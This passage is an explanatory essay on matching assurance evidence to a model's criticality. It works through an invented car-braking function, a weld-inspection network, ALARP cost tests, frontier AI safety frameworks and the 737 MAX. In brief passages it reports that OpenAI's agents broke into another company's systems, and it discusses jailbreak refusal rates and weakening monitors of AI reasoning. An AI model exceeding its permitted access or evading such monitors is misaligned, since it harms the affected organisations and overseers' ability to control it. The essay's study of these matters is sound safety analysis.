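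Surve and colleagues wrote the evidence themselves, so the gap between 89.9% and 34.3% can't be used to draw conclusions about real companies. They applied the same cut-off of 2.5 to every practice, so the 34.3% doesn't show how many practices reached their own targets. The targets are more useful for judging sufficiency, because a practice with an average of 2 might be good enough where little is at stake but inadequate where someone could die.

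They also applied the method to an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. Another vehicle had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath it. They rated two weaknesses as major: the company's communication about the accident, and the control logic that made the taxi move again. Both were at the initial level, three levels below their target. Fixing the communication requires changes in management, while fixing the control logic requires changes in the software, but an ordinary audit would have given both weaknesses the same grade.

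Public records were enough to assess only 51 of the 159 questions. Surve and colleagues marked the other 108 as "not assessed" instead of assuming that the practices were missing. This is a sensible rule for any assessment of sufficiency. They haven't yet tested whether different assessors would give the same scores. They also acknowledge that reaching a target doesn't establish that the system is safe. A company might monitor and improve its detector very well while the detector still misses too many people.

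### Verdicts for the braking function

Suppose the car still has its original radar, so every part of the camera chain needs level D evidence for both missed pedestrians and false stops. The team applies Hawkins and Kelly's strictest tests of trustworthiness throughout, but uses their wording for high criticality to judge the detector. The evidence in this table is invented:

| Part | Main evidence | Most serious defeater | Verdict |
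|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 200,000 labelled pedestrians; an outside firm rechecked a sample of the labels | Only 40 are wheelchair users | Insufficient |
| Pre-processing | A proof that the code rejects repeated images; outside tests with a faulty camera | The proof assumes that the camera's clock works, but a second clock now checks it | Sufficient |
| Detector | 3,000 representative encounters without a miss | Even the limit for the whole function requires 29,956 | Insufficient |
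| Stopping-distance formula | Track tests on dry and wet roads | In the wet, the car needed 3 metres more than the formula predicted | The claim is false |
| Tracker and braking logic | Independent tests of every condition | A developer dismissed the problem of people passing behind parked vans without recording why | No verdict yet |
| Radar, missed pedestrians | Ordinary quality records | None that matters, because the team doesn't rely on the radar for this | Sufficient |
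| Radar, false stops | The supplier's field records from another car | The radar is mounted higher on that car and may register fewer manhole covers | Insufficient |

The formula needs attention first. Relevant, well-run tests showed that the claim about it is wrong, so more tests of the same kind won't help. The claims about the photographs, the detector and the radar may well be true, but the team can't yet show it. Once someone explains the decision about parked vans, the team may find that the tracker is fine or that nobody ever checked.

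The function as a whole is therefore insufficiently assured. An average would hide this, because two of the seven rows are satisfactory and most of the others have a fair amount of evidence.

Sufficient evidence for each of the seven parts still wouldn't be enough for the whole model. When a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car can still stop in time if it loses the first 15 images. Suppose the pre-processing code may reject up to five images in a row after a camera glitch, and the detector may miss a pedestrian in up to 12. Each limit looks safe on its own. But if the code rejects five images and the detector then misses the pedestrian in the next 12, the car loses 17 images and hits the pedestrian, although both parts stayed within their limits. The team therefore needs a separate claim about how the parts work together, supported by tests of the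 complete function.

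## What to do when the evidence falls short

The braking function can't go into service yet, because several of its parts lack the evidence that level D requires. The team has seven possible responses:

| Response | What it changes | In the braking function |
|---|---|---|
| Gather better evidence | Raises the evidence, if the results are good | Test with more wheelchair users |
| Improve the model | Changes the model, so some old evidence may no longer apply | Retrain the detector |
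| Add a safeguard | Lowers the requirement for existing parts, but the safeguard needs evidence too | Fit the better radar |
| Reduce the model's influence | Lowers the requirement | Warn the driver instead of braking |
| Narrow the use | May lower the requirement or make existing evidence more relevant | Work only up to 30 km/h |
| Accept the shortfall openly | Changes neither | The approval authority signs for a stated gap |
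| Reject the model | Removes the requirement | Leave all braking to the driver |

The FDA's draft framework for AI in drug development includes most of these options. If a model's credibility is too low for its risk, a company can add other kinds of evidence to reduce the model's influence, check the model more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise it has to reject or revise the context of use. The framework lists more rigorous checks and more development data as one option, but new data usually mean retraining the model and testing it again, while stricter checks leave the model unchanged.

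The FDA's options for AI don't include openly accepting a shortfall. The agency is more flexible about physics-based simulations of medical devices. In the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on its final guidance, Pras Pathmanathan said a company that misses some of its credibility goals may still be able to justify why the results are sufficient.

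Lowering the requirement is legitimate if people actually rely on the model less. Smith and colleagues give an example from Alzheimer's disease, in which a model's predictions would let a trial recruit fewer than the 1,000 patients it would otherwise need. In an earlier trial, the predictions removed 15.9% of the variance in one of the two main outcomes, which would justify recruiting about 840 patients, but Smith and colleagues suggest 900. Even if the predictions were useless, a trial of 900 would still have more than an 86% chance of detecting the treatment's effect, compared with 90% for 1,000 patients. However, they chose 900 using the outcome that the model predicted better. For the other outcome, the predictions removed only 4.5% of the variance, which would justify recruiting 955.

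Reducing the model's influence can also reduce its benefit. Suppose the braking function only warns the driver, which requires less evidence about false stops. If the driver takes a second to react, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop. It would hit a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead, an accident that automatic braking would have prevented.

### As low as reasonably practicable

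British safety law lets someone stop reducing a risk once it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board established that a company may omit a practicable measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A company must therefore still take a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth.

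HSE has no formula for "grossly". One rule of thumb from the 1987 inquiry into Sizewell B allows costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies the idea to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using 2003 values for deaths and injuries, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. If that is multiplied by ten, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. But the inputs to such calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more, so even a safety measure costing £200,000 wouldn't clearly be too expensive.

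The checklist also limits how a company can use the calculation. The company can't use it to justify an intolerable risk, or to justify departing from established good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. The second limit is less useful for learned models, because there is little established practice to compare them with.

### Model risk in a weld inspection

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply the test to models. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation. They define model risk as the expected impact of using a model:

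R = Σ P(s) × P(o | s) × I(s, o)

Here s is the true situation, o is the model's output and I is the impact of that combination, with benefits counted as negative. The sum covers every combination of s and o. A model whose output nobody uses therefore poses no risk beyond its development cost. The definition also lets us compare the model's risk with the risk of existing practice.

Their example is a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. Di Francesco and colleagues compare three ways of working: an inspector examines every image, the network works alone, or an inspector checks only the images in which the network reports one of the two more serious defects, which are cracks and lack of penetration (missing metal in the joint). The expected cost per image includes inspection, repairs and the consequences of missed defects:

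| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Network and inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The best choice depends on the share of welds that are sound. If the three types of defect are equally common, using the network and an inspector together is cheaper than full inspection when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. The threshold is 82.4% if every defect is porosity and 87.2% if every defect is a crack.

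The network recognised all 60 examples of lack of penetration in the test, but 60 successes don't rule out an occasional miss. The statistical method puts the probability of a miss at 1 in 64. A failure costs about £97,500 on average, so the risk of a miss adds about £1,520 to the expected cost of each weld, while doing without the inspector saves only £350.

The comparison assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic but chose it as the hardest benchmark for the network. If inspectors missed even 2% of welds with lack of penetration, inspection would cost about £5,240 for each weld with that defect, more than using the network alone.

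They also calculate the value of further testing. For 100 images that all show lack of penetration, perfect knowledge of the network's reliability would be worth at most £5,107. They regard model risk as ALARP once further verification would cost more than the benefit it brings. This is a weaker test than HSE's, which requires the cost to be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The £5,107 isn't really a measure of safety either. If inspectors are perfect, more tests of the network can't make the welds safer, and are valuable only because they might show that the company can stop paying inspectors. The method is sound, but to use it for an ALARP decision, a company would need realistic error rates for its inspectors and would have to count harm to people separately from savings.

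### A numerical target and reasonable effort

A team can do everything reasonably practicable and still have a dangerous model. A detector that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build, but a car that relied on it alone would regularly run stop signs. A team can also meet a numerical target but leave out a cheap improvement that would have saved lives, and the target may become outdated as the technology improves.

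Safety researchers have proposed requiring developers to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the failure rate is below a fixed limit. Developers would also have to show that they had taken all reasonable measures to reduce the risk further.

The two claims need different evidence. Tests on data the developers have never used can support the numerical claim. Records of how they built and analysed the model can support the claim about effort, for instance by showing that they kept trying new training settings until the improvements became negligible. Nobody can set a sensible universal number for this work, so the developers monitor what each measure achieves and stop when the gains no longer justify the effort.

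If the detector misses its target after all reasonable effort, the team must either put in more effort than would otherwise be reasonable or not use the detector in that role. Even if the detector meets the target easily, the team must make any remaining improvements that take little effort. Checking that the team has made all reasonable effort is harder than checking that the detector meets its target, because there is little data on which measures make neural networks safer.

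### What another test campaign is worth

Suppose the braking team could run another test campaign for £300,000 (all figures here are invented). It estimates a 10% chance that the function has a serious undiscovered fault and a 40% chance that the campaign would reveal such a fault if one exists. The campaign therefore has a 4% chance of finding one. Finding it before the cars are on the road would save £10 million after the cost of the repair.

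The expected benefit is 0.04 × £10 million, or £400,000, which is £100,000 more than the campaign costs. The campaign would break even at a 3% chance of finding a fault. If the chance of a fault were 5% instead of 10%, the benefit would fall to £200,000, less than the cost. Under the ALARP test, however, the team might still have to run the campaign if most of the loss were harm to people, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

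The team is unlikely to know the chance of finding a fault this accurately. Even if it had records of 50 similar campaigns, two of which had found a serious fault, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 14%. The expected benefit could then range from about £50,000 to £1.4 million. The loss is uncertain too. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives figures for 2024/25, but HSE warns that they are considerably uncertain and recommends testing how much the result changes when the figures are varied.

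A test also has no value in this calculation if the result couldn't change what anyone does. If the manufacturer would sell the car whatever the campaign found, the £300,000 would be wasted. Di Francesco and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating verification where it would most help a decision, which isn't necessarily where the uncertainty is greatest.

The calculation is most useful for choosing between campaigns. If it shows that a campaign is poor value, the existing evidence may still be insufficient, because the campaign may be badly designed and the detector still far from meeting its target.

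### The temptation to lower the rating

Lowering the criticality rating is often the easiest way to make the existing evidence sufficient. A team that needs thousands more tests may conclude that the driver would probably notice the pedestrian anyway, or that the harm would be less severe than it first thought. Either may be true, but the team has much more reason to look for arguments that lower the rating than for ones that raise it.

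A good way to judge a lower criticality rating is by what has changed in the system or its use. For example, if the manufacturer limits the function to parking speeds, the car can no longer brake hard in fast traffic. But adding "the driver remains attentive" to the context of use doesn't change how the car or driver behaves.

Some rating methods make it easier than others for a team with weak evidence to argue for a lower rating. Pathmanathan recommended that companies consider both the severity and probability of harm when they rate the consequence of a wrong decision. This makes sense for ordinary risk management, but it lets the team justify the lower rating by arguing that harm is unlikely.

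Independent rating of criticality is one safeguard. UK banking regulation calls for an independent validation function that challenges how a bank develops and uses its models, as Di Francesco and colleagues describe. They recommend that safety auditors also evaluate model risk independently. When a rating is disputed, it would help if the reviewer hadn't seen the test results or the cost of further tests, since neither affects how much harm an error could cause.

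Another safeguard is to fix the rating and the thresholds before the results are known. For device simulations, the FDA recommends that companies explain in advance why their planned evidence would be adequate, and submit it with the risk rating for feedback. Companies then judge adequacy again after the study. A company can still argue afterwards that a missed goal doesn't matter, but reviewers can compare that argument with the original one.

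Safety law can also limit the choice. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the regulator can't accept a less protected option just because it is significantly cheaper.

A reasonable rule is that anyone who proposes a lower rating has to review all the inputs, including those that might raise it, and keep the old rating on record next to the new one. A complete ban on lowering ratings would prevent teams from correcting a first rating that was too high, and would encourage them to start with a low rating.

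### Running the braking function silently

The braking team temporarily reduces the function's influence to zero. The manufacturer installs the software in 200,000 cars with the brake command disconnected. It processes the images and records when it would have braked, but the driver does all the braking. An error can't cause a false stop as long as the software can't reach the brakes, so the team needs level D evidence that it can't.

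This lowers the requirement immediately and lets the team gather far more evidence than test tracks can provide. If each car has one relevant encounter with a pedestrian in ten years, the fleet has 20,000 a year and reaches the required 29,956 in about 18 months. If each car also spends half an hour a day in town, the fleet collects the 30 million hours needed to assess false stops in 300 days, compared with about ten years for a thousand test cars.

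The team has to correct the stopping-distance formula first, since it knows the formula is wrong in the wet. If the team retrains the detector later, it has to restart the count, although it can replay recordings it hasn't used for training. The cars also mustn't rely on the detector to choose what to record, or the pedestrians it misses will never appear in the data. Recording whenever the driver brakes hard would capture many of these pedestrians, but not those the driver avoids by steering.

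Even this fleet won't encounter enough wheelchair users to settle the doubt about them. They make up one in 5,000 encounters, so the team can expect about six in 18 months, but a limit of 0.01 on the miss rate requires 299 encounters without a miss. The team will have to stage most of those on a test track, and the brakes should stay disconnected until it has done so.

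## General-purpose models and models that change

The braking function performs one task in one kind of place, so the team could rate its criticality before gathering any evidence. A general-purpose language model has no fixed task. Suppose a hospital uses the same model to draft appointment letters and to suggest drug doses. A clerk checks each letter against the booking system, and an error that gets through wastes a patient's morning. An error in a dose could kill the patient, and a tired doctor may have little else to rely on. The letters are therefore green on NASA's scale, and the dose suggestions are red.

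No single rating suits the model. If the rating were based on the most dangerous use, the hospital would need evidence about drug doses before it could use the model to send a letter, and other customers may have even more dangerous uses.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains the difficulty through the steps engineers follow to build critical systems. They first describe the environment and what the system must do there, then look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these deal with the hazards. The developer of a general-purpose model can't complete these steps without knowing where people will use it, so whoever builds the application has to. Aviation already works this way, since the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

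Bloomfield and Rushby still want model developers to work through representative applications in detail, not only the worst imaginable ones. Small harms add up when a model is widely used. A model that gives harmful advice once in 100,000 conversations will do so 1,000 times a year if people have 100 million conversations with it annually.

### The criticality of a decision

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend rating the decision that an evaluation supports as well as the system. They mean the decision to rely on the system, and they ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed and whether people could recover from it. NASA instead rates the decision that the model's output informs, such as how thick to make a heat shield.

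Two decisions about the same model can differ greatly in how easily they can be reversed. A developer that offers its model over the internet can withdraw it the next day, but if it publishes the model's weights, other people will have copies that it can't recall.

In the braking example, suppose a hidden fault would injure one person a month for every 10,000 cars, and the manufacturer needs a month after the first injury to trace the cause and switch the function off. If all 200,000 cars have the function, the fault will injure about 20 more people in that month. If the manufacturer starts with 2,000 cars, the expected number is 0.2. Starting small makes the decision much less critical, but the function is as critical as before because a pedestrian in front of one of those 2,000 cars is in just as much danger. The team therefore still needs level D evidence.

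### Safety frameworks and critical-systems engineering

Developers of the most capable models have written their own rules, called safety frameworks. A framework applies to all of a company's frontier systems, while a safety case is an argument that one system is safe (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

Bloomfield and Rushby compared the company and national frameworks of 2024 with the engineering of critical systems and found large gaps. The frameworks relied on methods that give very low confidence, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. When testers found a problem, developers adjusted the model. Engineers with weak evidence for a component would usually add a guard instead, like the simple monitor that can back up a neural network in a car.

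They think that applying the same methods more rigorously won't close the gap, because a critical system may need a failure rate many orders of magnitude lower than an everyday one. They also point out that no modern aircraft has crashed because its makers failed to verify software against its requirements. The failures came earlier in development, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, where nobody had dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Developers who test a general-purpose model more thoroughly, without a hazard analysis for each use, are neglecting the steps where failures have led to accidents.

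Part of this criticism is now out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic both describe safeguards in their current frameworks, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and monitors that can stop a model's actions. The lack of a defined context of use is harder to fix, and the companies largely use thresholds for what a model can do instead.

### Capability thresholds in place of criticality

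OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if its capabilities significantly increase an existing danger of this kind, and the Critical threshold if they create a new kind of danger. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

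| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When evidence is due | Before release at High; during development as well at Critical | Every 3–6 months, with an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| What it covers | Capabilities, routes to severe harm, how well the safeguards work, remaining risk | Threats, test results, safeguards, remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it |
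| Who judges it | An internal advisory group recommends, company leaders decide, a board committee oversees | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Outside review | When the company considers it warranted and it is available | Compulsory if a model passes the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it |

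The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic. Crossing a threshold mainly changes what Anthropic has to argue, since the reports are due anyway.

These thresholds resemble criticality levels because a higher one requires stronger safeguards and better evidence. In biology, OpenAI considers how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. This is similar to NASA's model influence, which takes into account what other information a decision-maker has.

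The biggest difference is that engineers rate a pedestrian detector by assuming it fails, whereas a model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous when it succeeds. The thresholds are therefore of very little use for judging ordinary errors, and a model could suggest fatal doses every day without crossing any of them. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is closer to criticality because it depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI system and what it can access.

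The people who judge the evidence are also less independent. Hawkins and Kelly's strictest standard requires a separate organisation to check critical evidence, and in aviation a regulator gives the final approval. At both AI companies, leaders of the company that wants to release the model decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Anthropic says that third parties would ideally determine which safety arguments are adequate.

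Both companies may also take their competitors into account. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI says so publicly, and its own safeguards remain stronger. A carmaker can't lower its detector's level because a competitor sells a worse one. Anthropic argues that the world may become less safe if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue. That could justify continuing, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence about the model. Anthropic's rules partly reflect this, since its reports must acknowledge significant absolute risks, and its board and the Trust must approve a decision that depends heavily on a comparison with competitors.

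Anthropic's thresholds used to be more like assurance levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treated these levels as a criticality scale. Since February 2026, the policy has instead recommended that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic has adopted part of this recommendation as its own plan but says it can't commit to all of it alone. The change resembles a move from a DO-178C checklist to a safety argument, which also adds flexibility but makes it difficult to say how strong the argument must be.

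It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. This is a sensible way to treat a borderline case, like choosing level D when a hazard could be C or D.

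### The first Critical model

OpenAI applied its top threshold, Critical, for the first time in 2026. Its 2025 framework did not yet specify sufficient safeguards for Critical models, and required the company to halt further development until it did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company had early signs that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and that the company's agents had recently broken into another company's systems. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It also announced that it would revise the framework.

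*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and judged OpenAI's safeguards sufficient for release. The threshold therefore had real consequences, but OpenAI was still setting some of the requirements when the model already existed and had yet to be assessed against them. The braking team would be in a similar position if it chose its miss limit when the finished detector was already on the test track.

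Some of the published evidence shows improvement more clearly than sufficiency. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get round its cyberattack restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, but the announcement doesn't give a minimum acceptable rate. A refusal rate is also harder to interpret than a pedestrian detector's miss rate, because attackers can look for weaknesses and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give someone a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI has other safeguards meant to catch such people, and the evidence for those matters at least as much as the refusal rate.

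### Classification by law

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies most AI systems by use. It bans a few uses and treats others as high-risk, either because the AI is part of a regulated product or because the use is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring. The hospital's dosing tool would probably be high-risk as a medical device, while its letter-writing tool would not. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work.

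The Act has a separate class for general-purpose models with systemic risk. As adopted, it presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, including against deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models and a California law.

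The amount of computation is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to capability and doesn't reflect how a model is used. A model classed as having systemic risk could write the hospital's letters harmlessly, while a much smaller model could suggest fatal doses. The hospital therefore can't use either the legal class or a developer's threshold as its criticality result.

### Rating a closed model

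The hospital can assess criticality without seeing inside the model. The assessment depends on what a wrong dose would do and how much the hospital's doctors rely on the suggestion, and the hospital knows both better than the developer does.

Evidence is harder to obtain for a general-purpose model. The hospital can't examine the training data, so it can't argue that the data are relevant and complete, as AMLAS requires. Published test scores may be too high if the test questions were in that data. The developer's safety reports mostly concern catastrophic misuse. The hospital can test the model itself on unpublished cases, and it can get reports from outside evaluators and contract terms that fix the model's version or guarantee notice of changes. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities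 and limitations.

Suppose the hospital allows at most one dangerous dose to reach a patient for every 10,000 suggestions. The number of failure-free tests it needs, at 95% confidence, depends on what happens to the suggestion next:

| Check on the model's dose | Dangerous doses the check must catch | Permitted rate from the model | Tests of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
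| Doctor | 9 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Automatic dose checker | 99 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 299 |

The last row is the guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It moves much of the burden from a closed model to a simple program that the hospital can inspect. But the guard has to catch the errors this model makes. If it only checks that doses are within a permitted range, it will accept a normal dose of the wrong drug.

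The model may also change without the hospital's knowledge. Repeating 100 test cases every month would almost certainly reveal an update that made 5% of the answers wrong, but would have only about a 10% chance of revealing one that made 0.1% wrong. A contract that fixes the version is therefore much better.

This problem is smaller when the model does its work in advance. If the braking team uses a closed model to label street photographs, the labels it has already checked stay the same even if the developer later changes the model. But if the labels were unchecked, level D would extend to the training data, and the team would need strong evidence about the labelling model or an independent check of the labels.

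### When a verdict expires

Safety engineers maintain a safety case throughout a system's life, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes. A change rarely makes all the evidence useless:

| Change | What expires | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Test results for the old model, including joint failures with other parts | Checked data and labels, proofs about unchanged code, unused recordings |
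| New use | The criticality rating and the argument that the evidence is relevant | Results for conditions that both uses share |
| Changed inputs | Results for the affected inputs and the overall failure rate | Separate results for unaffected conditions, which the team can reweight |
| Growing reliance | The criticality rating and the verdict | The test results, now set against a stricter requirement |

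Recordings from the silent trial become a weaker test each time the braking team uses them to test a retrained detector. A detector that just misses the reliability requirement has a 5% chance of getting through 29,956 encounters without a failure. If the team tests ten such detectors and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40%. The team should use other data to choose between candidates, then test only the chosen one on the recordings.

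A new version of a model can also weaken a whole type of evidence. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to monitor this text for signs of trouble. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December post from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, although it is also better behaved. Monitoring the written reasoning is still useful, but finding no signs of trouble now gives less assurance that nothing is wrong. Developers also can't assume that a monitor tested on one model will work as well on the next.

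A small change of use can have a large effect. Suppose the manufacturer raises the braking function's speed limit from 50 to 60 km/h. With the same brakes, the car now needs almost 25 metres to stop instead of 18. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the detector must now detect them in the first image, whereas before it could miss them in the first 15. The old records of which images it missed are still accurate, but the same misses would now cause a collision.

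The developers' rules for repeating an assessment mostly apply to models that have become more capable. OpenAI also requires another review when a significant change, such as releasing the weights or letting customers retrain the model, makes its existing reports inapplicable. But it doesn't normally require extra safety measures for a smaller version made from a model below the High threshold, unless that version seems unexpectedly capable. This is reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't suit the hospital, which would need to repeat all its tests because a smaller version may be worse at doses.

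The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems is broader. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning do not if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The braking team could likewise record, next to its verdict, which changes would invalidate it and which tests the team would then repeat.

The hospital's doctors may come to rely on the model more, like the ship's officer who stopped reading the weather reports. Suppose they caught nine in ten dangerous doses when the model was new, and the hospital ran the 2,995 tests this required. After a year of good suggestions, they catch only half. The model's permitted rate of dangerous doses falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and the hospital now needs nearly 15,000 tests. The 2,995 results still count if the version hasn't changed, but they are a fifth of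 what the hospital needs. The braking team doesn't have this problem, because its test requirement never relied on the driver paying attention.

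## What experience shows about criticality-based assurance

If a criticality rating is too low, every later step can look satisfactory while the system stays dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear example. It is much harder to show that teams which rate criticality correctly and match their effort to it end up with safer models or more accurate verdicts.

### How Boeing rated MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft flew at a steep nose-up angle. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It acted when a single sensor showed too steep an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the pilots countered it and the reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds later. Two aircraft crashed after false sensor readings, one in Indonesia in October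 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's safety analysis. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, Boeing had classified unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Boeing's rating rested on several assumptions about the pilots:

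- They would readily notice the tail moving, because a wheel in the cockpit turns, the flight path changes and the control column gets heavier.
- They could return to level flight without exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the force on the column.
- If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway tail and follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves it.

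Boeing's assumptions were the same for all its models and consistent with FAA guidance. Pilots also faced the failure in a simulator, but Boeing moved the simulated tail directly, without simulating what made it move. In the accidents, the false reading also set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Nobody had tested whether pilots would pick out the right procedure amid all these warnings.

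A different crew had met the same fault on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight. The captain switched off the electric motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew landed safely. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few. The NTSB found that the crews responded differently on the three flights and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

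MCAS had also changed during development. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how a relatively benign function for high-speed turns became a much more aggressive one that also worked at low speeds. Boeing reconsidered the hazard rating after a change in March 2016, and kept it at "major" after pilots evaluated the function again in a simulator. This second test was of little help because it left out the same alarms as the first. JATR also found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments or adequately reviewed its assumptions.

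The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues. In both cases the software did what its designers had specified, as it had on the Airbus at Warsaw, so neither issue was a programming error.

### How a low rating spreads

Because Boeing had rated the hazard "major", it had to show that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for that rating. A "catastrophic" rating would have brought stricter requirements and would probably have made relying on one sensor much harder to defend. The FAA was poorly placed to correct the rating. JATR found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's planned certification work was adequate.

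The same false reading that triggered MCAS also set off cockpit alarms that made the right response harder to find, so the pilots were not the independent fallback that the rating relied on.

The team could easily make the same mistake with the braking function. Suppose it had assumed, without evidence, that drivers catch nine in ten missed pedestrians, and had relaxed the limit on failures from 0.01% to 0.1% of encounters. It would then need 2,995 failure-free tests instead of 29,956. A function that fails in 0.05% of encounters, five times the original limit, has a 22% chance of passing the shorter series and practically no chance of passing the longer one. If it passed, an auditor would find that the team had met its requirement, and more tests would confirm this. Neither the audit nor the tests would reveal the error, because they don't check the assumption about drivers.

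An excessive rating spreads in the same way, but a team has more reason to question a rating that requires extra tests. A sensible rule is to support any assumption that lowers a rating with evidence as strong as the original rating would require. Such evidence can be difficult to get for assumptions about human behaviour. The NTSB cites a joint study by the FAA and industry that found in 2002 that no method was available to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB was still asking the FAA to develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots.

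### Whether assessors agree

A second, independent rating might have raised doubts about MCAS if assessors tend to disagree about doubtful cases. Three recent papers on other subjects include small tests of whether raters agree.

*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help engineers rate hazards under ISO 26262, provides the evidence closest to criticality. Two functional-safety engineers independently reviewed ratings of severity, exposure and controllability, along with safety goals and other details, and agreed on about 90% of them. Two teams rating hazards on their own would probably agree less often, because these engineers had trained on the same borderline examples and the ratings came from analyses that experts had already reviewed. If the 90% applied separately to severity, exposure and controllability, and the disagreements were independent, the engineers would agree on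 all three only about 73% of the time.

In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated security threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. They matched the original rater's severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. They filled in 21 separate factors, and the researchers derived the band from these instead of asking the raters to choose it. This may be a good way to reduce disagreement, but raters who answer the same questions can still share a wrong assumption.

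Agreement was lower when assessors judged evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one level in 96.7%, but a one-level difference can decide whether a part passes. A recurring problem was that a project's documentation included a check, but it was unclear whether anything enforced it.

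None of the three tests had separate teams rate the same model from scratch, gather evidence and reach a verdict. Agreement between teams would also be weak evidence that they were right, since the FAA accepted the mistaken assumptions behind Boeing's rating.

### Records that look like evidence

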